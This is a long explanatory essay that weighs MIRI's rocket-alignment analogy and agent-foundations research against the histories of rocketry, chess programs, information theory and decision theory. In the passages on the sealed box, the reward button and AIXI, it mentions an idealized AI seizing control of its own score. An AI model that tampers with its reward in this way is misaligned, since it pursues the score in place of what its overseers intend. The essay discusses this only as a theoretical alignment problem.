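Newton himself imagined a cannon on a mountaintop, firing level with the ground at higher and higher speeds. Ignore the air and the height of the mountain, and let the Earth be a sphere of radius *R* = 6,371 km. In *t* seconds the ball falls by *gt*²/2, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². It also travels a distance *vt* sideways, and over a short distance *d* the ground curves away from a level line by *d*²/2*R*. The ball therefore stays at the same height if

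$$\frac{g t^2}{2} = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx 7.9 \text{ km/s}$$

At 7.9 km/s the ball falls 4.9 meters in the first second and the ground drops away by the same amount, so the ball returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes, which solves Beth's problem. At 7 km/s the ground drops by only 3.8 meters in that second, so the ball gets closer to the ground and eventually hits it.

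From the answer, a rocket builder would learn several things that Alfonso doesn't know. An object stays up because it moves sideways fast enough, so it needs neither wings nor a running engine, and its weight makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the cannon is, and if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it is about 3,600 times weaker there. The formula then gives a speed of about 1 km/s, which matches the Moon's actual speed, so the Moon is falling around the Earth just as the cannonball is. The Moon moves by its own width in less than an hour, and a rocket that took three days to reach the spot where the Moon was at launch would miss it by more than 260,000 km.

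But the answer leaves out nearly everything about the rocket. Real air would destroy a ball moving at 7.9 km/s near the ground. A rocket also has to carry its own fuel, and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out what this costs in an equation he published in 1903:

$$\Delta v = u \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel and *m*₁ is its mass without. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a rocket must weigh about 14 times as much full as empty to gain 7.9 km/s. Fuel then makes up 93% of its full weight, even before allowing for air resistance and the climb. The two formulas don't help engineers keep the engine from exploding.

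### From the simple case to the real one

Beth argues that anyone who could plan a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and that since nobody can solve it, nobody can plan a landing. The argument is valid, and its first premise is true for rockets, because the same laws govern both cases and the real journey only adds complications.

The premise isn't true of every skill. A baseball player who can't calculate the path of a ball in a vacuum can still catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting how he runs. Someone who can't solve the simple case can't plan the real one in advance, but might still succeed by making corrections along the way.

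Beth has another reason for preferring sharply stated problems, and it doesn't depend on this premise. When she explains to people with elaborate designs why a rocket might miss, they answer that theirs won't do that. Their designs are so vague that nobody can prove them wrong, so nobody learns anything from the argument. If the problem is exact, one person can claim that a design does one thing, another can show that it does something else, and they can look for a fix. This is a good reason to study simplified agents, even for someone who doubts that the results will carry over to real ones.

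### Steering along the way

Alfonso would fit the spaceplane with fins, keep the Moon in the window and steer back toward it whenever he drifted off course. Beth agrees that nobody can predict every gust of wind, and says she never meant to launch a rocket without correcting its course afterward. But she suspects that fins stop working at high altitude. She thinks a rocket already on a good course could still make corrections, while one on a bad course couldn't turn around like an airplane.

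Apollo 11 shows that she was right about rockets. The burn that sent the spacecraft from Earth orbit toward the Moon added about 3,000 meters per second to its speed. Planners had allowed for four corrections on the way out, but the crew needed only one, a three-second burn that changed the speed by about 6 meters per second, or 0.2% of the original change. The crew did have to steer, as Alfonso said they would, but such a small correction was enough only because the course was already nearly right. Navigators also needed celestial mechanics to calculate the correction.

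A reader noted that Alfonso's method works from low orbit. A pilot who points at the Moon and fires the engine as it comes over the horizon will get there. The method doesn't help someone who has yet to reach orbit.

The dialogue offers much less support for the claim that steering will fail for AI. When Alfonso asks why the fins would stop working, Beth says they can go into that later, but she never does. Readers can answer the question themselves for rockets, because they know that fins push against air and space has none, but they have no comparable knowledge about very capable AI systems. The premise that people can't rely on trial and error therefore needs its own defense.

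### What rocket builders learned from theory and from failure

The theory of orbits came long before spaceflight. Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in the *Principia* in 1687. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 270 years after Newton's book. The LessWrong post *an extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that astrodynamics, the study of how spacecraft move, only really developed from the 1930s, beginning with the work of Samuel Herrick. According to the post, Newtonian mechanics would be very useful to anyone trying to reach the Moon for the first time, but it would not be enough, because many of the other problems were at least as hard.

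Engineers solved many of those problems by learning from failed attempts. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 km in January 1959. By the time Luna 2 hit it that September, four other Soviet Moon probes had been lost in launch failures. A reader of the dialogue left out those four and counted Luna 2 as success on the second attempt. The reader took this, along with the successful first attempt to land people, as a sign that engineers can do difficult things without much trial and error. The first six spacecraft in the American Ranger program, which was meant to photograph the Moon up close, also failed. Most of these missions failed because of faulty equipment rather than a mistaken theory of orbits.

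The main engines of the Saturn V, the rocket that launched Apollo 11, are a good test of Beth's 0% estimate. In early tests, the fuel sometimes burned so unevenly that it destroyed the engine. Engineers had no theory good enough to work out how to prevent this, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the burning settled down quickly after each blast. The final design worked, although they could not have argued rigorously in advance that it would.

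So rocket builders needed theory to aim their rockets, and they needed trial and error to make the engines. Beth's analogy supports MIRI if aligning an AI system is more like aiming a rocket, but MIRI's critics could say just as fairly that it is more like making an engine. The history of rocketry doesn't settle which comparison is better.

The failures were also survivable, which weakens the use of rockets to argue that people must get AI right the first time. After a SpaceX rocket exploded before reaching orbit, Yudkowsky used the event to repeat his warning. A commenter on *the rocket alignment problem part 2*, a post about the explosion, objected that, as far as they knew, nothing had ever needed to be perfect on the first try, and that examples of people choosing to improve things through repeated attempts are no evidence that AI needs to be.

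A reader of the original dialogue made a related point by writing an extra scene. In it, Alfonso says that the first few rockets may miss, as new machines always do. Beth replies that the first one to fly high enough and miss will destroy the Earth, which Alfonso finds far-fetched. The reader wanted to show that the original leaves out the main reason for urgency. Another reader answered that the dialogue was meant to explain what kind of work alignment needs, and that other writing covers the deadline. That is a fair defense, but it means the analogy supports less of MIRI's case.

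### Readers who were not persuaded

The 2020 reviewer thought the analogy was elegant but unfairly favored MIRI's case. Once engineers understand trajectories, they can use that knowledge directly, because they control a rocket's thrust and direction. The reviewer couldn't see what the corresponding controls would be for an AI system. Such a system's behavior depends on its goals and surroundings as well as on how it makes decisions, so a theory of decisions alone wouldn't be enough to control it. And if people gave it the right goals, it could presumably improve its own reasoning better than they could. The retro blackmail case partly answers this last point, since the CDT agent there would pay to avoid an improvement to its reasoning.

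Another reader, new to MIRI's research, came away less convinced of its value. This reader expected AI researchers to be much more competent than Alfonso, didn't see why the analogy should count as strong evidence, and found Taylor's argument far clearer. One defender said the dialogue was only meant to convey how MIRI saw its work, not to argue that MIRI was right. If so, it is unfair to criticize the dialogue for proving nothing, but reading it also shouldn't make anyone more confident in the research.

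A parody on LessWrong attacks the analogy to defend agent foundations research. It is set in 1666, when an asteroid is heading for Earth. Other scholars are studying cannonballs and falling stones, but a scholar named Isaac first wants a general theory of "Throwability" so that he can work out what to throw at the asteroid. He looks foolish because data about cannonballs could only help him. Many laws of motion are mathematically possible, and he can find the actual ones only by watching things move. So if alignment were like rocketry, it would be hard to understand why anyone would study agents without studying existing AI systems.

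The writer then offers a different comparison, in which Isaac is thinking about "fluxions", a vague idea about what cooling coffee and swinging pendulums have in common. He fears that some fluxions will be dangerous, and people tell him to study coffee. He refuses because coffee may be a small and unusual part of the subject. He knows that he may make no progress, and the writer accepts that Isaac's idea may point to differential equations or to nothing. This is a more honest description of the bet on agent foundations than the rocket dialogue, but it gives an outsider less reason to fund the research.

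### Whether the theory needs experiments

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends working without experiments. He wants to understand something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. Very powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks existing AI models don't show the behavior that interests him. He has spent his life among agents, as other people have, and he thinks he needs to understand what he already knows more than he needs new data. He compares this to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers.

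In a long reply to Altair, a critic objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Supporters of agent foundations also take most of their examples from physics, and the critic asked why anyone should expect agency to resemble physics. Computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea that turned out to have a neat formal definition. The critic added that people and current AI systems are both partly agent-like, so a theory that describes neither is unlikely to apply to the first dangerous system.

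Altair answered that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This compares poorly with Newton, whose theory gave a figure for the Moon that he could check against its known distance and the length of the month. A commenter offered one successful prediction, that language models would be reasonably good at approximating a theoretical ideal of prediction without being trained for it. But the commenter called the connection very loose, and the prediction concerns learning rather than decisions.

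### Momentum or fitness

The critic's question about physics was already part of this debate in September 2018, when the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because the equation would have to describe the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought realists would find it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory, and he connected his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about realism.

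His main reason was that every example of intelligence we have is messy, including animals, people and neural networks. A commenter added an example from computing, the problem of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps. A more complicated method takes about *n*^2.8 steps, and one that takes about *n*^2.4 is far more complicated still. If even this problem has no neat best solution, the commenter saw little reason to expect one for intelligence.

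Other commenters thought Ngo was wrong about fitness. One pointed out that fitness has a simple definition, the expected number of an organism's descendants, and that biologists have a mathematical theory of evolution although they can't calculate the fitness of a particular bird. Ngo replied that people could learn from such a theory that species adapt faster when predators are around, but not how to build a better bird. The other side answered that builders don't have to copy birds. Airplanes are faster and simpler than birds, and a designed AI system could likewise be easier to understand than a brain.

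Someone else imagined two groups of early astronomers. One insists that the planets must move in circles, and the other says that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the answer. Ngo replied that the story works because it is about planets. If the groups were studying what makes people happy or new companies succeed, he said, the one that kept running experiments would do better. He thought that choosing examples from physics was a good sign that someone held a realist view of rationality. If so, anyone who finds the rocket dialogue convincing has probably already accepted the view in dispute.

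Philosophers have since made the same objection in more general terms. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast realists, who think intelligence is one general capacity, with pluralists, who think it is many capacities that depend on their surroundings. Realists point out that physics has universal laws even though the world is complicated. Pluralists reply that this comparison takes for granted that intelligence is made of universal building blocks. One realist measure, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, scores an agent π by adding up how well it does in every environment μ:

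$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

*V* is the agent's success in an environment, and *w* is the weight that environment receives. Desert ants navigate home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, which works well on featureless ground and badly in a forest. Suppose an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while an animal that uses landmarks scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the ant averages 0.50 and the other animal 0.55. If the desert gets a weight of 0.8 and the forest 0.2, the ant averages 0.74 and the other animal 0.40. A pluralist would say that only the choice of weights makes either animal more intelligent than the other.

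Pluralism also has costs. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every successful way of coping counts as intelligence, the word no longer explains much. MIRI's work on decisions also doesn't require a single ranking of minds. Löb's theorem is as exact as any law of physics, and it creates the same difficulty for any agent that acts only on formal proofs. But exact results like this may not apply to systems that don't reason by proof, and today's neural networks generally don't.

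Ngo, who framed the objection, has since written in a comment on Altair's post that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticized. He even thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't argue for his new position in that comment.

### Whether MIRI's case depends on realism

Demski placed rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but still thought agent foundations was worth doing. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists that they should want to discover evolution, and its critics to someone answering that biologists don't need it. He also thought people could build on a concept like fitness. Biologists had used it to develop the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

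Shah replied that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take antidepressants, not what makes animals fit. He noted that the rocket dialogue relies on physics, where theories are precise enough to build on, and he couldn't think of a comparable case where a better understanding of fitness had helped people build something large. Demski answered that a safety argument doesn't need a precise model of everything. Computer security experts, for example, look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do.

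Shah and Demski had partly been talking about different things. Shah took the denial of realism to mean that a theory of rationality could be only about as exact as a theory of liberalism, while Demski had in mind something like the theory of evolution. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* has its hesitant title because people disagree even about what the disagreement is.

Shah thought MIRI had to believe three things: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it would happen soon enough to matter. His list did not include realism. He accepted the first claim, had some sympathy with the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he thought the chances of success without a theory of ideal agents were so poor that he worked on the assumption that one could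 arrive in time.

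## The comparison with Shannon's work on chess and on communication

Soares defended MIRI's choice of problems by comparing its work to Claude Shannon's work on chess. Shannon, a mathematician and engineer, could start from the known rules of the game, whereas Newton needed observations of the Moon to find out which laws of motion hold. Shannon could therefore explain how a machine might play perfectly, decades before any machine could beat the world champion. Soares hoped to do something similar for machines that act in the real world.

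### Problems that remain on a computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares explained that the institute looked for problems by asking what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Researchers might imagine, for example, having a computer the size of Jupiter and wanting an AI system to pursue a very simple goal. If they still couldn't write the program, they were missing an idea, and slow hardware and complicated human values were not the only obstacles.

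MIRI then selected problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that other researchers were unlikely to solve in the course of making AI more capable, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine. Soares thought few readers would object to these filters, but he expected readers to doubt that the original question leads to research that helps with real systems, whatever their design.

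A solution in principle is a procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Soares thought that most AI research, including deep learning, looked for practical ways to solve problems that people could already solve in principle. He wanted MIRI to work on problems that no one yet knew how to solve even in principle.

He gave image recognition as an example of a problem with such a solution. Suppose an indestructible box shows a picture, asks a question about it and scores the answer. With unlimited computing power, a program can treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that don't fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the answer with the highest expected score. This is a limited version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learning agent.

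Suppose two guesses remain, a program of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. AIXI gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight proportional to 2^(−*ℓ*), so the shorter one gets four times the weight, and their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts a score of 1 for answering "cat" and 0 for "dog". The longer one predicts 0 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The expected scores are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "dog", so the agent answers "cat".

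The box has to be indestructible because the program selects plans only by their score. If the program could open the box and make it show the top score forever, an exhaustive search would probably find that plan and select it.

### The diamond machine

Soares then described a problem that he thought nobody could solve even in principle. The Jupiter-sized computer has access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories, and its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take anything apart to get the carbon. The program has to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contain.

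AIXI's method models the world with programs that correctly predict what the machine will sense, but nothing in them is labeled "carbon". This doesn't matter with the box, which outputs a score, but the diamond machine has to find the atoms inside its model. It might also begin with a model in which atoms are the smallest things and later learn that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal has to still apply after that change. People start with concepts like rocks and other people and add finer levels as they learn, but Soares knew of no formal account of how they do this.

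Programmers could avoid the difficulty by having someone press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond. But the machine would then be working for button presses, and Soares didn't think people could always get good behavior this way from a system much more intelligent than the person pressing the button.

Decision theory becomes relevant at the prediction step. A program facing the sealed box can try each answer in its guesses about the box and compare the predicted scores. The diamond machine is an embedded agent, part of the world it is modeling, so an accurate model would already include the plan it is going to choose. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe this as having to optimize an environment that is not "of type 'function'".

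CDT and FDT give different accounts of what would happen under another plan, and a bigger computer wouldn't help the programmers choose between them. *Unbounded analysis*, an Alignment Forum wiki page explaining MIRI's method, gives the simpler example of an agent that could drop an anvil on its own head, a problem nobody has solved even in principle. AIXI doesn't solve it because its definition assumes that the world can affect the agent only through its senses.

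The ranking step depends on the other two. If the machine had a correct prediction with the carbon atoms labeled, it would only need to count atoms. Soares chose diamond to make this step easy, and it would be much harder for a goal such as human welfare.

One reader of Soares's post suspected that the puzzle about atoms came from assuming unlimited computing power. A machine with unlimited computing power can replace its rough models with a single detailed one, and then has to find carbon in it. A real machine lacks the computing power to do this, so it would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had. The reader expected AI researchers to solve this version of the problem anyway, by experiment. If so, the problem doesn't meet MIRI's requirement that others be unlikely to solve it. The objection doesn't remove the puzzle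 about prediction, because a machine with limited computing power is also part of the world.

*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges a related danger, that a simplification can remove the problem being studied. A researcher studying how an agent could trust its successor might let the agent simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, so the work no longer addresses the interesting question of how to trust something more capable than oneself. The page recommends that researchers state exactly what they have simplified away and make it a new requirement. It also treats a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

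### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel toured the United States with an automaton that seemed to play chess. In his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. He also argued more generally that no machine could play chess. In a calculation each step follows from the one before, so he could easily imagine gears carrying it out, as in the English inventor Charles Babbage's calculating machine. But in chess, as *Unbounded analysis* condenses his point, "no one move necessarily follows any one other", and the opponent can always do something unexpected.

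Poe had not thought of a game tree. A machine can list all its possible moves, all the replies to each, and so on until every line of play ends, and then work backward. It doesn't need to know which move must come next, because the list includes everything the opponent could do.

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three possible replies to each, and the game then ends. A win for White counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

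| White's move | Results of Black's three replies | Result if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| C | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |

Black wants the lowest number in the row, so White should choose the row whose lowest number is highest. That is move B, which guarantees a draw. Move A wins against two of the three replies, but loses to a competent opponent. In symbols, White chooses the move *i* that achieves

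$$\max_i \min_j f(i,j)$$

where *j* is Black's reply and *f* is the result. This rule is called minimax. A full game of chess has many more layers, but the rules force it to end after a finite number of moves, so the same method would play it perfectly.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how long a machine would take to choose a move by checking every line of play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10^120 lines. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. His figures imply a much longer time, about 10^106 years.

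By the time Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, programmers had found ways to search the tree with much less work, including alpha-beta pruning. In the example, suppose a program has already found that B guarantees a draw. If it then finds that Black's first reply to C wins for Black, it can skip the other two replies, because C is already worse than B. The program's choice is still as good as a full search would produce. Programmers needed the idea of a tree before they could invent such a shortcut.

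Soares concluded that someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program. *Unbounded analysis* makes the stronger claim that people who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power definitely can't solve it with less. This is true in the sense that any program that works on a small computer also works on a large one, but the programmers don't have to understand the solution. If they train a neural network until it plays well, they may know no more than before about why its moves are good.

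### What Shannon's paper was about

Soares described Shannon's paper as explaining how to program a computer to play perfect chess. Shannon does explain this, but only in a short passage, and he immediately calls it impractical. Most of the paper is about his stated aim, a machine that could play "a tolerably good game".

Shannon proposed to stop the search after a few moves and estimate who was ahead. His rough formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. A player with an extra knight who is two pawns behind is ahead by 1 point. In the game tree he drew, which uses estimates like these, White can choose from three moves. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The arithmetic is the same as in a perfect search, but the numbers at the ends of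 the branches are estimates.

Even looking three moves ahead for each side was too slow. It meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at a million positions a second, and Shannon expected the program to play badly. He preferred a program that followed only the promising lines, as masters do. In one experiment he cited, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions across 16 lines.

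For about two decades, programmers followed Shannon's advice to search selectively. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made fuller searches stronger. This helps Soares's case, because the stronger method was closer to Shannon's solution in principle than to the practical approach Shannon preferred. But programmers had to run both methods to learn which was stronger.

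The discovery that chess has a perfect strategy predates Shannon. He took the result that every position is a forced win for one side or a draw from a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published a version of it in 1913. Shannon's contribution was to connect the theory with a computer. Zermelo's work supports the claim that theory can come long before machines, since he published it 84 years before Deep Blue's victory. But he was studying the mathematics of games and wasn't trying to prepare for chess computers.

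Shannon did answer Poe, but on a different argument. In the original essay in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe noted that the automaton sometimes lost, and argued that a true machine would always win, because once an inventor had found the principle for winning one game, extending it to all games would be no harder. Shannon pointed out that this doesn't follow. Poe had assumed that finding the principle was nearly all the work, but programmers needed 47 years after Shannon's paper to beat the world champion.

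Poe's general claim had already failed by then. Shannon mentions a machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914. It played a king and rook against a human player's king and always forced checkmate, using explicit rules for that one ending. *Unbounded analysis* concedes that Poe might have discovered game trees if he had tried to build gears that picked out legal moves, but defends theory by arguing that someone at a whiteboard might discover them faster.

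### The theory of communication

Shannon is better known for his 1948 theory of communication, but MIRI's writers seem to have rarely appealed to it. *MIRI's Approach* and *Unbounded analysis* both cite him for chess. Nate Soares's 2018 update took its main examples from infinity, electromagnetism and calculus. It also listed Lagrange and Hamilton's reformulations of Newton's mechanics, Cauchy's overhaul of calculus, the slow acceptance of complex numbers and the formal foundations of mathematics. The comparison with information theory comes more from readers on LessWrong. One described Shannon's measure of information as a simple mathematical core for the everyday idea of surprise, and said people could use this core to judge approximations in messier cases.

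It is arguably a better example of deconfusion than chess, because it corrected a mistake that practical engineers were making. Suppose a noisy line carries ones and zeros and flips each bit with probability 11%, independently of the others. The sender can repeat each bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. The receiver then gets a bit wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has probability

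$$3 \times 0.11^2 \times 0.89 + 0.11^3 \approx 0.034$$

Sending three copies cuts errors from 11% to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. Five copies cut errors to about 1.1% and take five times as long. Before Shannon, engineers generally believed that the sender must slow down without limit to make errors vanish, as these figures suggest.

He proved that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his central quantity, entropy, as a measure of how uncertain the value of a variable is. For a bit that flips with probability *p*, the entropy is

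$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the line can carry up to 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of message for each bit sent. With *p* = 0.11, the entropy is almost exactly 0.5, so the limit is one half. At any fixed rate below that, the sender can make errors as rare as anyone likes without slowing down any further, by encoding longer and longer stretches of the message together.

A rough count shows why. If the sender transmits 1,000 bits, about 110 will flip, in any of roughly 2^500 likely patterns. The receiver could see any of 2^1,000 strings. If the sender uses only strings whose likely corrupted versions hardly overlap, there is room for about 2^1,000 ÷ 2^500 = 2^500 of them. That is enough to give every 500-bit message its own string, which works out to half a bit of message for each bit sent. Shannon showed that strings picked at random nearly always work, provided the sender stays a little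 below this limit and uses long enough blocks.

This was also a solution in principle. A receiver who compared each block with every permitted string would take far too long, and engineers didn't have practical codes that came close to the limit until the 1990s. But in the meantime they knew how much better their codes could get.

Shannon's 1948 work on communication cleared up a confusion about devices that were already in common use, so it gives less support to doing foundational research before the systems exist. People had used electric telegraphs for about a century, and Shannon's colleagues at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked with noisy lines every day.

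### Turing, Church, Kolmogorov and AIXI

Soares's other precedents are just as mixed. In 1936, before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each gave an exact definition of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He showed that a single such machine can imitate all the others, and that no machine can decide in every case whether another will ever stop. *Unbounded analysis* suggests that this work is the main reason Shannon found it easier than Poe to see how a machine could play chess.

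Turing's paper is probably the best case for theory coming first. But Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer a century earlier, although he never finished building it. And in 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer, apparently without knowing of the paper.

Andrey Kolmogorov, who set out the modern rules of probability in 1933, ended long-standing confusions among mathematicians. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Under Kolmogorov's rules, one has to specify the possible outcomes and their probabilities first. Bertrand hadn't, so his question has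 no single answer. But gamblers and insurers had been making good use of probability without these rules since the seventeenth century.

AIXI is the most recent precedent and the closest to MIRI's subject. Soares reports that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on Hutter's theory, as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI. Since they weren't trying to build AIXI, this is better evidence that the theory encouraged them than that it helped with their designs. *Unbounded analysis* argues that AIXI was useful because Hutter had defined an agent completely, which let people state exactly how it would go wrong, for example when it can tamper with its own score.

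In 2013, MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* added Judea Pearl's work on causation as another example. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether people can learn what causes what without experiments. In the 1990s Pearl and others showed mathematically that they sometimes can, and engineers then wrote software to do it. But MIRI acknowledged in the same post that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering.

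### Machines that came before their theory

In other fields inventors built first and understood later. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, 112 years before the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives it off at *T*₂, measured from absolute zero, can turn at most

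$$1 - \frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

of that heat into work. With a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C the limit is about 19%, far above what engines of that kind achieved. Only an ideal engine that ran infinitely slowly could reach it, so Carnot too had found a solution in principle. He found it by thinking about engines that already worked.

Another case, from biology, came up in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. One participant recalled the computer scientist David Bau describing how many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to explain life from first principles. Von Neumann, for instance, designed an abstract machine that could build copies of itself. But James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 with the help of X-ray images. Another participant argued that breakthroughs are usually rare because people have to look at data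 in a new way, not because they lack data. Both points fit DNA, since other researchers had seen some of the same evidence.

Deep learning is the hardest case for MIRI, because it concerns AI itself. Soares wrote in 2015 that researchers were improving neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. A reader replied that researchers did have some theory, including Bayesian inference, but that AI resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by trying them out. Soares argued that the designers of 1970s expert systems, which relied on large collections of hand-written rules, could also have said that the world was too messy for anything neater, and that Pearl's methods would have proved them wrong. The reader answered that Pearl's methods had quickly replaced hand-written rules in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In most others,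 the rules survived until neural networks replaced them.

Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine model the world at many levels. He strongly expected the programmer to explain an algorithm, but considered that the reader might expect the programmer to say that they didn't know either and had just trained a big neural network for a long time. The second reply is much closer to what developers of large language models could say today. By 2018 Soares had acknowledged that someone can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, though he maintained that probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning.

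### What the examples can show

Soares claimed that people have a reasonably good record of developing theories decades in advance, but he picked his examples for their success. Five successes would be a rate of 50% if people had made ten attempts and 1% if they had made 500, yet the list of successes would look the same. Failures are easy to overlook because they leave no useful theory behind. In the seventeenth century, for example, Gottfried Leibniz hoped to create a language in which people could settle disputes by calculation, but he never managed it.

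Critics who cite steam engines are also choosing their examples. Steam engines are evidence that practice can come before theory, which MIRI never denied. Soares, like Bensinger, argued that people who build without probability theory have a harder time telling when a method will fail. For example, if a designer gives a possibility a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The system can then never learn that the possibility is real. A designer who knows the theory can look for such zeros before running the system.

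MIRI claims that building without theory is possible but unsafe, at least where people may not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Most of the examples on either side provide little evidence about this. A bad chess program only loses games. Steam boilers killed people throughout the nineteenth century, which supports the claim that building first is dangerous. But engineers made them safer largely through inspections, better materials and construction rules, after learning from many explosions what was needed.

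Shannon's theory of communication comes closest to what MIRI wanted, because it gives engineers a guarantee of reliability in advance. The guarantee depends on the noise level. If the line begins to flip 20% of bits instead of 11%, the limit on the rate of reliable communication falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and a code that was nearly perfect at a rate of 0.45 stops working. Engineers can detect the change by sending a known message and counting the errors. A theory of very capable AI would also rest on assumptions, and its users would need some way to check them before relying on the system.

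## Whether the decision theory research reduced the confusion

Engineers can test Shannon's theorem by counting errors on a noisy line. MIRI's decision theory allows no such test, and Soares judged deconfusion by asking what people can write down now that they couldn't write down before. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, named three questions that he thought MIRI's work had answered:

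- Does any simple rule earn more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and also more than EDT in cases like the smoking lesion?
- Can realistic agents that aren't identical cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without letting others exploit them?
- Can a large class of agents learn about each other without ruling out the truth from the start?

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. But the agent still updates on what it sees, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it knows how the coin landed.

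Dai's updateless theory does not update on observations, so its agent pays. LessWrong's page on the theory describes it as weighing consequences the way EDT does. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares combined the two lines of work in functional decision theory. They kept the causal graphs, let the agent choose policies, and defined the theory precisely enough for philosophers to compare it with CDT and EDT.

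Dai had started from a different puzzle, about what an agent should believe when it may be one of several copies or may have forgotten an earlier day. Suppose an experimenter puts a woman to sleep, tosses a fair coin, and wakes her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, he then erases her memory of Monday and wakes her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 when she wakes.

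Now suppose that at each waking he offers her a ticket for *c* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of buying loses *c* on heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) on tails, so before the toss it is worth

$$-\frac{c}{2} + \frac{2(1-c)}{2} = 1 - 1.5c$$

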